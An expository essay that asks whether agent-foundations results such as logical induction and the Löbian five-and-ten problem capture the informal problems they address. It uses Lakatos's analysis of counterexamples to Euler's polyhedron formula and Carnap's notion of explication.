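# Whether the theorems of agent foundations capture the informal problems behind them

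## The informal problems and the theorems offered for them

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, make decisions and trust itself. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program. Philosophers and statisticians had worked on some of the field's problems for decades before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley concerned with AI systems smarter than people, gathered them into one research programme. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the programme along with six supporting papers. MIRI introduced the name "agent foundations" in July 2016, when it retitled the overview to distinguish that agenda from a new one on machine learning.

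Soares and Fallenstein's overview, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), starts from the worry that a system can behave well in every test and then do something quite different outside testing. So its designers should know exactly what problem they want it to solve, and why they expect it to solve that problem. Soares and Fallenstein thought that work on specifying the problem could begin at once, with pencil and paper. The work has continued since, and Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of an annual survey of technical AI safety, listed ten papers under agent foundations in December 2025.

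People who work in agent foundations say it is an odd kind of research. *Agent foundations* (Alex Altair, 2025) describes it as an attempt to understand agents in the real world by almost entirely mathematical methods. Altair adds that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Most of the disputes about the field's theorems come from that uncertainty.

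### Four questions in ordinary words

The problem of logical uncertainty is how to judge a mathematical claim that you haven't had time to check. More generally, logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. Soares and Fallenstein picture a box with a complicated machine inside. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. You might know every lever and pulley in the box and still be unable to say which chute, because tracing the ball's path takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it treats anyone who knows the machine as knowing where the ball comes out.

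Another difficulty is that a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, but he is outside the game and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the world and smaller than the rest of it, so she can't store an accurate model of it. The usual way to learn from evidence is to list possible worlds and strike out those that your observations contradict, but Emmy can't write down even one of those worlds in full.

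Decisions become puzzling when others can predict them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Its choice can't cause the copy's choice, so by ordinary causal reasoning it should defect, and both defect. But the two programs were always going to make the same choice, and both would have done better by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein count defection here as a mistake, though *Embedded Agency* is right to call such cases contentious. Even those who agree that it's a mistake need to know what counts as a copy, including whether the same algorithm in another programming language qualifies, or a program that matches the original 98 percent of the time.

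The last problem is how an agent can trust its future self. An agent that can rewrite its own code has to judge a successor smarter than it is. It can't work out what the successor would do in every situation, since then the successor wouldn't be smarter, so it needs general grounds for trust. An agent that relies on formal proof can't use the obvious argument, which is that its own reasoning is sound and its successor reasons in much the same way. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent using such a system can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same one.

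### The 87,653rd digit of pi

Logical uncertainty has the simplest worked example. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask how sure you should be that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7.

A computer could settle the matter quickly, but suppose you don't have one to hand. There are ten digits and you know nothing that favours any of them, so you would probably say 10 percent. A ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7 would be worth about ten cents to you. (Even this isn't a theorem about pi. Nobody has proved that sevens make up a tenth of its digits.)

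Standard probability theory rules that answer out. One of its laws says that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B.

The law is hard to give up because every case in which A is true is also a case in which B is true, so B can't be less probable than A. For example, a card drawn from a pack is at least as likely to be black as to be a spade.

Now let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If the digit is a 7, then B is a mathematical truth, so there is no possible case in which A holds and B fails. A therefore implies B, and by the law Pr(B) is at least Pr(A), which is 1. The theory requires you to be as certain of B as you are of A. If the digit is not a 7, the same steps give "the digit is not a 7" a probability of 1, and B gets 0. So the theory allows B only a probability of 0 or 1, and you have to compute the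 digit to find out which.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare two ways of not knowing what a computer will output. In the first, the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Thinking harder won't tell you how the coin landed, but once you look at it, you can use Bayes' theorem to revise your beliefs. In the second, you know the input and the program, which computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. You can work out the answer just by thinking, and doing so should change your beliefs without any new observation. Probability theory handles the first case well but provides no method for the second.

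All of this was known before 2016. The statistician Leonard Savage had complained that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to obey the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the complaint and thought it was completely general. The worry is also not confined to MIRI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that probability theory assumes agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

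The classic betting argument for the laws of probability is no more lenient toward someone who doesn't know a digit of pi. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses you money however things turn out, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws on the ground that anyone who breaks them will accept one. Suppose you will buy or sell, at ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit will buy from you if it is 7 and sell to you if it isn't, so you lose ninety cents a ticket in the first case and ten in the second. Pi couldn't have had a different digit there, so your loss was certain from the start. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the sensible reaction that this standard is far too strict, since you fail it whenever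 you meet a bookmaker who knows one logical fact more than you do.

A natural repair is to apply the law only after you have proved that A implies B. Hacking suggested something along these lines in 1967. This permits 10 percent, but it also permits 3 percent and 99 percent, since nothing constrains you until you have the proof. People wanted a theory on which 10 percent is the *right* answer for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

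### What a program can do, and how fast

The theorems offered for these problems concern idealised agents, and a few notions from the theory of computation fix how idealised they are.

Something is *computable* if a program can produce it and then stop, as a program can for any digit of pi. It is *uncomputable* if no program can produce it, however long it runs. The standard example is a complete list of which programs halt and which run forever. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, is also uncomputable, although every environment among its hypotheses is computable.

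Some uncomputable things are *limit-computable*. No program can produce them and stop, but a program can revise its guesses until they settle on the right answer, though there is no general way to tell when they have settled. The list of halting programs is an example. For each program, you can start by guessing that it runs forever, then run it and change your guess if it stops. Your guess will eventually be right, but if the program does run forever, watching it will never confirm this.

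A computable function can still take far too long to compute. Computer scientists call a program *polynomial-time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or the cube. They use this as a rough stand-in for "efficient", because the usual alternative is a running time that doubles with each small addition to the input. But a polynomial-time program may still be useless in practice if the constants in its running time are large enough.

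A *bounded agent* has limited time and memory for computation, as every real agent does. An *asymptotic guarantee* is a property that holds as time goes to infinity, with no useful bound on when it begins to hold. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if late digits of pi are hard to predict, their reasoner's probability for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 percent as n grows. The theorem doesn't determine the reasoner's probability for the 87,653rd digit or any other particular digit.

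To make decisions, an agent also needs a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action, the textbook agent averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the highest average. With utility measured in cents, a ticket that has a 10 percent chance of paying a dollar has an average utility of ten.

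### Three parts of every case

When someone offers a theorem as the answer to one of these problems, it helps to distinguish three things. The *formal result* is a definition and what someone has proved about it. The *bridge claim* is the unproved statement that whatever satisfies the definition answers the informal problem. The informal claim, which rests on both and is usually the one people remember, is that the problem is solved or that we have made great progress on it.

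*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may trade. It proves that there is a computable reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. For the bridge claim, Garrabrant and colleagues say they believe that this criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning about logical facts". They call their work a partial solution and list its drawbacks. MIRI made a bolder informal claim in *New paper* (2016), a blog post from the July before *Logical Induction* appeared, which promised news within weeks of "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty".

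Checking every line of the proof would not test the bridge claim, as a deliberately poor definition shows. Suppose we call a reasoner *eventually right* if the probability it gives each sentence ends up at 1 when the axioms of arithmetic prove the sentence and at 0 when they disprove it. If the axioms are consistent, a reasoner can meet this definition by giving every sentence a probability of 1 until a mechanical search finds a disproof, and then dropping it to 0. The proof takes two lines. Yet before the search reaches our digit, this reasoner is certain that the digit is a 7 and also certain that it is an 8, a 3 and each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar case to explain why good behaviour in the limit isn't enough. Their reasoner is fully confident of two incompatible claims about a program's output until it can run the program.

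Improving the two-line proof would not support the bridge claim, because a proof starts from a definition and the phrase "good reasoning" never occurs in it. Support has to come from cases and our judgements about them. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what would count as a satisfactory solution, so their 2017 paper lists twelve desiderata instead. They built their criterion to meet two of them, that the method be computable and that it resist exploitation, and then showed that the other ten follow. This seems to me to be real evidence for the bridge claim, since a bad definition would be unlikely to satisfy the other ten by accident.

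It is still informal evidence, because the list records what seemed desirable to people, and a reader may think it omits something important, such as speed.

An anonymous critic of the field, commenting on Altair's essay, objects that mathematics gives an unjustified air of certainty until you know that the model suits the problem. Soares and Fallenstein conceded something similar in 2014. They wrote that it wasn't clear how far probabilities over logical sentences capture the reasoning of a realistic agent, but they thought such probabilities were a useful place to start.

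Sometimes a theorem itself refutes the claim that a formal definition captures the informal problem. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks like a fair definition of choosing the better option.

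The reason is Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

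This piece of mathematics is correct. The mistake is to believe that the definition expresses what it is to choose the better option, and rejecting that belief requires a premise that no one proved, namely that a sensible agent takes the $10. Everyone accepts that premise here, but in most of the field's disputes the corresponding premise is less obvious, and it is harder to tell what an objection is aimed at. For example, a critic who complains that a guarantee arrives too late to be useful might be disputing the definition, the bridge claim, or only the word "breakthrough".

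## Lakatos on what a counterexample refutes

A critic may refute a mathematical claim itself, or only one step in the argument for it. The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos worked out how to tell which has happened, using a formula about solids that anyone can check by counting. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is set in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher offers a proof of the formula and pupils attack it. Footnotes match the pupils' moves to those of real mathematicians, most of them from the nineteenth century. John Worrall and Elie Zahar edited this article and three later ones into a book in 1976, two years after Lakatos died. Lakatos usually gets the credit for this way of studying mathematics, but Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg point out in *Kneebone and Lakatos* that the British logician G. T. Kneebone had published something similar in the 1950s.

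### Counting corners, edges and faces

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces. If it has V vertices (corners), E edges and F faces, we can calculate V − E + F. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a tetrahedron, which is a pyramid with a triangular base, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that he kept getting 2, and he conjectured that this is true of every polyhedron.

The teacher's proof goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. The teacher imagines that the solid is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber, then cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but only one face is lost, so if the formula is true, V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.

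Next, draw diagonals across the regions of this flat network until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

The last step is to remove the triangles one at a time until only one is left. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, and the total stays the same in both cases. For the remaining triangle, the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the network's total was also 1, and the original solid's was 2.

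Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought that Cauchy's proof put the formula beyond doubt. But each step rests on a lemma, a smaller claim that the argument needs, and Cauchy's lemmas are open to question. Lakatos's teacher is content with that because he regards a proof as a way of breaking one conjecture into several, so that critics have more claims to examine.

The pupil Gamma challenges the last step by removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's network. This removes one face but no edges or vertices, so the total falls by 1 and the lemma is false. The cube still obeys Euler's formula, however. Lakatos calls this a *local counterexample*, a case that refutes one step of the argument for a conjecture.

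The teacher replies that he should have said to remove only boundary triangles. Gamma then finds an order in which removing the eighth triangle also removes two edges but no vertex, which raises the total to 2 and leaves two separate triangles. The teacher weakens his claim again, saying only that *some* order works, and another pupil points out that he hasn't said how to find it. None of these objections refutes the formula itself.

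Alpha describes a cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it. Each of the two surfaces has the vertices, edges and faces of a cube, so the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, not the conjectured 2. This is a *global counterexample*, a case that refutes the conjecture itself. It is also a local one, because it refutes Cauchy's first lemma. If you cut a face from the outer cube, the inner cube is still closed and won't stretch flat. Simon Lhuilier published this counterexample in 1812–13 after seeing crystals in a friend's collection that had other crystals inside them.

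Alpha also offers a picture frame. If the frame has a diagonal joint at each corner, its front, back, outer rim and inner rim have four faces each. That makes 16 faces, 16 vertices and 32 edges, so the sum is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The frame is also both a local and a global counterexample, since removing one face leaves a tunnel through it, and you can't flatten it without tearing.

Sometimes a global counterexample refutes none of the written steps of a proof. The conclusion then doesn't follow from those steps, and the argument must rely on an unstated assumption, which Lakatos calls a *hidden lemma*. Gamma's cylinder is an example. It has three faces (top, bottom and jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so the sum is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 rather than 2. With the lid off, it stretches flat. Every diagonal you draw also adds a face, but only because a cylinder has no corners and so no diagonals.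 Cauchy had assumed that diagonals can cut any face into triangles, but they can't do this to any of the cylinder's faces.

### What to do about a counterexample

The simplest response to a counterexample is to surrender. Gamma tells the teacher that "a single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten," and he wants to drop the formula and start again. The formula is false as stated, as he says, but it holds for cubes, prisms, pyramids and many other polyhedra, and someone who gives it up along with its proof will not find out why.

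*Monster-barring* means saving the claim by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. The pupil Delta does this to Alpha's hollow cube. He says it is two polyhedra, one inside the other, because a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid. Alpha then joins two tetrahedra along one edge, which gives a single surface with 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta answers that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. Gamma brings in Johannes Kepler's "urchin", a solid with twelve five-pointed stars for faces, which gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6, and Delta denies that a star is a polygon.

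By the time Delta gets to the picture frame, he says that through any point in space there must be at least one plane that cuts a true polyhedron in a single polygon. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières proposed this condition in 1890 to rule out solids with tunnels, and Lakatos wonders whether de Jonquières noticed that it also rules out some solids that have only a dent.

Each of Delta's definitions is clear enough, and textbooks still use one that August Möbius devised to exclude the joined tetrahedra. Lakatos objects to how Delta arrives at them. Delta presents each definition as what he had always meant, but his only reason for it is to avoid a counterexample. Alpha sarcastically suggests that he save time by defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula impossible to refute but also uninformative.

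A more honest response is *exception-barring*, which accepts the counterexample and restricts the claim. You might say that the formula holds except for solids with cavities or tunnels, but then you can't be sure that the list of exceptions is complete. Or you might limit the claim to a class that seems safe, such as convex solids, which have no dents, cavities or tunnels. The formula is true for all of these, but the restriction also excludes solids that satisfy it, such as an L-shaped block, for which 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

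With *monster-adjustment* you keep the definition and reinterpret the counterexample. Only the five triangular points of each star on the urchin are visible, because the middle of the star lies inside the solid. If you count those points as separate faces, the urchin has 60 triangles, 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. The count by stars and the count by triangles are each correct for their own way of dividing up the surface. But if you prefer the triangles only because they make the formula hold, the urchin gives no support to the formula.

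Lakatos prefers *lemma-incorporation*, which repairs a claim by turning the assumption that failed into an explicit condition. Here the repaired claim is that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron that you can stretch flat after removing one face (and whose faces you can cut into triangles with diagonals). The hollow cube and the frame don't meet the condition, so they no longer refute the claim. This differs from monster-barring because the frame still counts as a polyhedron, and because the new condition comes from the proof, so you know which step requires it and why.

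As Currie (1979) explains in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, the repair replaces "everything that is P is Q" with "everything that is P′ is Q", where P′ contains the conditions that the proof requires. This makes the theorem safer but narrower. It can now exclude solids that satisfy the formula, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016, revised June 2026) shows. If a cube has a square hole drilled through it, and the front and back each count as one ring-shaped face, the sum is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The solid satisfies the formula even though it has a tunnel and fails the condition. Two violations of Cauchy's assumptions cancel out, because the tunnel lowers the total by 2 and each ring-shaped face raises it by 1.

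If you add enough conditions, you arrive back at Alpha's joke that the formula holds for exactly those solids for which it holds. Currie therefore asks what the original aim was. If the aim was to find out how V, E and F are related in *any* polyhedron, then the frame is evidence about the general rule, not just a nuisance to exclude. For a solid with a single connected surface, g tunnels and no holes in its faces, the rule is V − E + F = 2 − 2g. A cube has no tunnels, so it gives 2, and the frame has one, so it gives 0.

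### A hidden lemma in calculus

Lakatos's other main example shows better than polyhedra what lemma-incorporation can achieve. With polyhedra, the method looks like tidying up. Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, considers this other example the clearer of the two.

In 1821 Cauchy published a proof about infinite sums of continuous functions, which are roughly those whose graphs have no jumps. He claimed that if such a sum converges at every point, the function it converges to is continuous as well. But consider

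sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the total rises in a straight line as x goes from −π to π, then jumps back down and starts again. Niels Abel pointed out in 1826 that the theorem had exceptions such as this one. He responded with what Lakatos calls exception-barring, restricting his attention to power series (sums of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on), where he could prove the result he wanted.

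Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's argument in 1847 and looked for the place where it broke. Let f be the total and let sₙ be the sum of the first n terms. To show that f doesn't jump, you compare its values at x and at a nearby point y:

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − sₙ(y)| + |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| + |sₙ(x) − f(x)|.

The middle term is small when y is close to x, because a sum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. The other two are small once n is large enough. But how large n must be can depend on the point, and the required n grows without limit as y gets closer to a jump. Cauchy's argument requires a single n that works for all the points. Mathematicians now call this condition *uniform convergence*, and with it the theorem is true. Abel's restriction had excluded many well-behaved sums. Seidel's condition includes many of them, and it also explains what goes wrong with the others.

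Lakatos later changed his mind about this case. Currie reports that Lakatos argued in the essay "Cauchy and the Continuum" that Cauchy had made no mistake, at least not of the ordinary kind. On this reading, Cauchy's number line contained infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number, and his theorem is true of that line. The series of sines would then be no counterexample to what he meant, and Seidel would have replaced Cauchy's claim instead of repairing it. Feferman, by contrast, credits Cauchy with removing infinitesimals from calculus. Whoever is right, we have to decide what Cauchy's words meant before we can say what the series refuted.

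### Consistent theories that describe the wrong thing

All of these proofs are informal, and a reader might hope that a fully formal proof would end such arguments. Lakatos addresses this question in *What does a mathematical proof prove?* (published posthumously in 1978), where he divides proofs into pre-formal, formal and post-formal. Cauchy's rubber-sheet proof is pre-formal because he had no list of axioms and relied on a shared idea of what a solid is. A formal proof proceeds from stated axioms by stated rules, so a machine could check every line. Post-formal proofs are about formal systems, and Gödel's proof that such systems can't establish their own consistency is a natural example. Lakatos counts both pre-formal and post-formal proofs as informal.

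He also objected to the common idea that an informal proof is just a formal one with some lines missing. In a passage that Currie quotes, he compares this with the mistake of early educationalists who thought of a child as a miniature adult and so never studied how children behave. If someone formalised Cauchy's argument, we could be certain that the formula follows from the chosen axioms, but we would still have to ask whether those axioms describe the solids we had in mind. That question comes up late in the 1976 book, when the class discusses a proof by Henri Poincaré that replaces intuitive geometry with vector algebra. The pupils doubt whether the algebraic terms mean the same as the geometrical ones, and Currie remarks that the book never really answers them. Two decades later, *Prove—once more and again* (1997) still described the connection between the two meanings of "mathematical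 proof" as an unsolved problem.

Lakatos treats this most fully in "A Renaissance of Empiricism in the Recent Philosophy of Mathematics?", a paper he first submitted to a journal in 1967. There he distinguishes two kinds of falsifier for a formal theory. A *logical falsifier* is a contradiction derived inside the theory. A *heuristic falsifier* is a theorem of informal mathematics that contradicts something the formal theory proves. In a passage that Currie quotes, Lakatos says that if we insist that a formal theory should formalise some informal theory, we may call it "refuted" when one of its theorems "is negated by the corresponding theorem of the informal theory". The quotation marks around "refuted" are his, and the condition matters. Someone who studies a set of axioms for its own sake, without claiming that they describe anything, can ignore heuristic falsifiers.

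Lakatos took his own illustration from arithmetic, according to Currie. Gödel's theorem makes it easy to construct a case there. We start with the usual axioms for the whole numbers and assume that they are consistent. Logicians can assign a code number to every possible proof, so "these axioms lead to a contradiction" becomes a statement about numbers: some number is the code of a proof that 0 = 1. We then add this statement as a new axiom.

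The enlarged theory is still consistent. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, the old axioms would prove their own consistency, which Gödel showed they can't do. Yet the new axiom is false, because no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction from the old axioms. The enlarged theory proves this for each number separately, and also proves that some number *is* such a code. These theorems don't lead to a contradiction, because a proof has finitely many lines and can't go through all the numbers.

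So no one will find an error in this theory by working inside it. But it is wrong as an account of the whole numbers, and its heuristic falsifier is the accepted informal truth that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. A heuristic falsifier refutes a bridge claim without refuting the formal result. Another heuristic falsifier is the belief that a sensible agent takes the $10 bill over the $5 bill.

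The informal belief may be the one at fault. Mathematicians once took it as obvious that every property determines a set. Bertrand Russell then asked about the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't. This contradiction was a logical falsifier, and it destroyed the informal theory of sets. Lakatos notes that some people concluded that no informal facts about sets were left for a new formal theory to contradict. He was more hopeful, and thought mathematicians could probably test conjectures about very large sets by their consequences in more elementary branches of the subject.

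When a formal theory and an informal belief conflict, logic doesn't determine which to give up, so a heuristic falsifier is only as strong as our confidence in the informal belief. Hardly anyone doubts that arithmetic is consistent, but many decision theorists doubt that a program should cooperate with its own copy. Recommending defection therefore counts much less against a theory than implying that arithmetic is inconsistent.

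### Whether success counts as evidence

Lakatos thought that heuristic falsifiers could count against a theory but that nothing could count in its favour. Shaffer (2015) explains why in *Lakatos' Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*. In what Lakatos calls a Euclidean theory, the axioms are certain and their truth passes down to the theorems. In a quasi-empirical theory, people judge some of the consequences directly, and if one of them is false, at least one axiom must be false. True consequences don't show that the axioms are true, because false axioms can also have true consequences.

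That last point is logically correct. Lakatos went further and held that true consequences don't make the axioms more probable. On this view, the ten further desiderata that Garrabrant and colleagues derived from their criterion would be no evidence that it captures good reasoning, only ten cases that failed to refute it. Russell, by contrast, thought that we believe some axioms mainly because of what follows from them.

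Russell's view is much easier to work with, and Lakatos moved towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a few years later he was urging Karl Popper, whose account of science had inspired his own, to accept that a scientific theory is more likely to be near the truth if it passes risky tests. The entry suggests that if this holds in science, it may hold for axioms too. A test counts for more when the theory could easily have failed it, and weighing desiderata this way seems better than giving them all the same weight or none.

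According to Shaffer, Koetsier complained that Lakatos never made clear what corresponds in mathematics to an observation. Shaffer replies that imaginary objects such as the hollow cube fill this role. This works for polyhedra, because everyone can picture the cube and count its corners. It is less convincing for very large sets, because people can't picture them and their informal judgements about them disagree.

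### How much of this makes mathematics fallible

Lakatos concluded from this that mathematical knowledge is as fallible as any other. His editors, Worrall and Zahar, thought he had gone too far. In notes to the 1976 book, they separate the certainty of a derivation from the certainty of what goes into it. Modern logic has made fully rigorous proofs possible, and they write that "there is no serious sense in which such proofs are fallible". People can still doubt the axioms, or doubt that the formal sentences faithfully translate the informal ones.

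The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts this with one qualification. Rigorous proofs are immune to the kind of counterexample that troubled Cauchy only because we have decided not to stretch the meanings of logical words such as "not" and "all" in the way that Alpha stretches "polyhedron". For instance, a proof that is valid in classical logic may be invalid in intuitionistic logic, which doesn't allow you to prove that something exists merely by showing that its absence would be contradictory. The qualification is fair, though few critics of a particular theorem would want to reject classical logic to escape that theorem. The editors' main distinction, between derivation and translation, still holds, since a derivation that is beyond doubt gives no reason to trust the translation.

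Feferman, a logician at Stanford, has broader objections. He agrees with a good deal of Lakatos's account but says that it plays "only one tune on a single instrument". Many important advances, such as the creation of group theory and the work that gave imaginary numbers a rigorous foundation, didn't begin with a counterexample. Lakatos also dates his method to Seidel's work in 1847, so he has little to say about how mathematics grew before then. Finally, Feferman says that guessing does end, since mathematicians finish proofs and move on, even if later generations see the results differently.

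Feferman's most serious charge is that Lakatos never explains what makes one proof better than another. Feferman thinks that mathematicians have informal standards for an adequate proof, that logic can explain those standards, and that Lakatos must be relying on them without admitting it. This seems right about proofs. Gamma's jigsaw objection succeeds because removing an inner triangle changes the total, and a logician can say exactly which line of the argument fails. But Delta and Alpha could not have used those standards to decide whether a picture frame is a polyhedron. Both had already seen Cauchy's proof, and it didn't settle the question.

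Currie makes a related complaint about Lakatos's rather quick dismissal of formal systems. Lakatos said that no mathematician wants to follow the dreary procedure a machine uses to check a proof. Currie answers that it was a great philosophical achievement to show that the question "is this a proof?" can have a definite answer. He also sees no reason why people who study formal systems couldn't use Lakatos's own method of proofs and refutations.

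Currie is less sure what to say about concepts that people stretch too far. Someone could insist on treating continuous functions as polyhedra, invent a meaning for their edges and faces, and announce that Euler's formula fails for them. Currie finds this example silly, but he thinks the problem is real because Lakatos has no way to separate a stretch that teaches us something from one that is merely annoying. Currie suggests that a worthwhile stretch leads to interesting new conjectures, but admits that this is hardly a satisfactory answer. Lakatos also has no general test for when an exact concept is a good replacement for a vague one, which Rudolf Carnap had tried to provide with his account of explication.

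## What it means for a definition to capture an informal idea

People can mean different things when they say that a definition captures an idea, and a counterexample to one of these claims may not refute another.

The most demanding claim is *agreement*, which means that the definition includes every clear case of the informal idea and excludes every clear non-case. Informal ideas usually have unclear cases too, and the definition may settle those either way.

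A weaker claim is that the definition states a *necessary condition*. Everything that fits the idea meets the definition, but other things may meet it too. For example, an ideal reasoner should eventually be right about what the axioms prove, but a foolish reasoner that starts out certain of everything will be too.

*Joint satisfiability* means that at least one object has all the properties someone has listed as requirements for a solution. Proving this is informative if people suspected that the requirements contradicted each other. It doesn't show that the object is a good solution, because the list may be incomplete, like the desiderata for logical uncertainty.

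Finally, a definition may be a *simplified model*. Its users know that it misdescribes real cases, as physicists know that no surface is frictionless, but they hope to learn something from it that is still true of those cases.

It can be hard to tell how much a definition of ideal reasoning explains about practical reasoning. In the comments on *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 post from the Embedded Agency series, one reader complains that many theories of ideal reasoning amount to "look at every practical strategy and follow the best", which is not itself a practical strategy. A strong chess player makes much the same moves as someone who consults every player in the world and weights their advice by their past results. But she isn't doing that, even approximately, so the rule doesn't explain why she plays well. Another reader replies with the example of minimax, which traces every line of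 play to the end of the game. Nobody can do this in chess, but a program that approximates it by looking a few moves ahead and estimating who is winning plays decently.

The critic answers that one ideal can have both good and bad approximations, and mentions the many series for π. Two of them are

4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …

3 + 4/(2·3·4) − 4/(4·5·6) + 4/(6·7·8) − …

After ten terms the upper series gives 3.0418 and the lower one 3.1418. Both approximate π, so that can't be why the lower one does better. This seems right, and it means that someone who defends a simplified model has to say which of its features carry over to practice. For minimax, the feature that carries over is looking ahead.

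### Zero correlation and zero information

A definition can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth, a researcher in the field, imagines engineers who want a device's stray radio emissions to carry no information about the signals inside it. They translate "no information" as "zero correlation".

Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio emission is Y = X². The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages. The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY = X³. The covariance is therefore 0, which means X and Y are uncorrelated. But an eavesdropper who picks up Y = 0 knows that X = 0.

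Zero correlation is a necessary condition for carrying no information, because independent signals are always uncorrelated. It fails as agreement, since this leaky device meets it. Claude Shannon's *mutual information* does better. It measures how much you learn about X, on average, by observing Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and it is zero exactly when the signals are independent. Here it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to specify X. The engineers could also keep their original definition but restrict it to signals with a joint normal distribution, for which zero correlation does imply independence.

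### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described *explication* as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The old concept is the *explicandum* and its replacement is the *explicatum*. Carnap didn't insist that the two agree.

Carnap had four criteria for a concept that replaces an informal one. It should be *similar* to the old concept, so that you can use it in most cases where people used the old one. It should be *exact*, with explicit rules for its use. It should be *fruitful*, meaning that it helps state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as *simple* as the other criteria allow.

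*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) discusses Carnap's example of physicists replacing the everyday notion of "warmer" with temperature. When one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has the higher temperature. Thermometers supply exact rules for applying the concept of temperature, and temperature appears in simple laws, such as the one relating it to the pressure and volume of a gas.

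All four criteria are matters of degree, and usefulness can outweigh similarity even in a clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that people once counted whales as fish without hesitation, and that Carnap approved of the biologists who stopped. So a heuristic falsifier doesn't automatically defeat an explication. Lakatos's pupil Delta could have defended his narrow definition of a polyhedron by appealing to its usefulness, but he would have had to admit that he was changing the concept and show what the new one was good for.

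Carnap's approach also leaves no room for a single correct replacement. His work on confirmation shows why this can be an advantage. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, and this might mean either of two things:

P(H | E) is above some high threshold, or P(H | E) > P(H).

If a positive test raises your probability of having a rare disease from 0.1 percent to 2 percent, it confirms the disease in the sense of making it more probable, but you probably still don't have it. Carl Hempel found that some plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Rudolf Carnap showed that some of these principles are about high probability and others about raised probability, so nobody has a reason to accept them all for the same concept. Carnap himself had mixed up the two concepts in parts of his 1950 book on probability.

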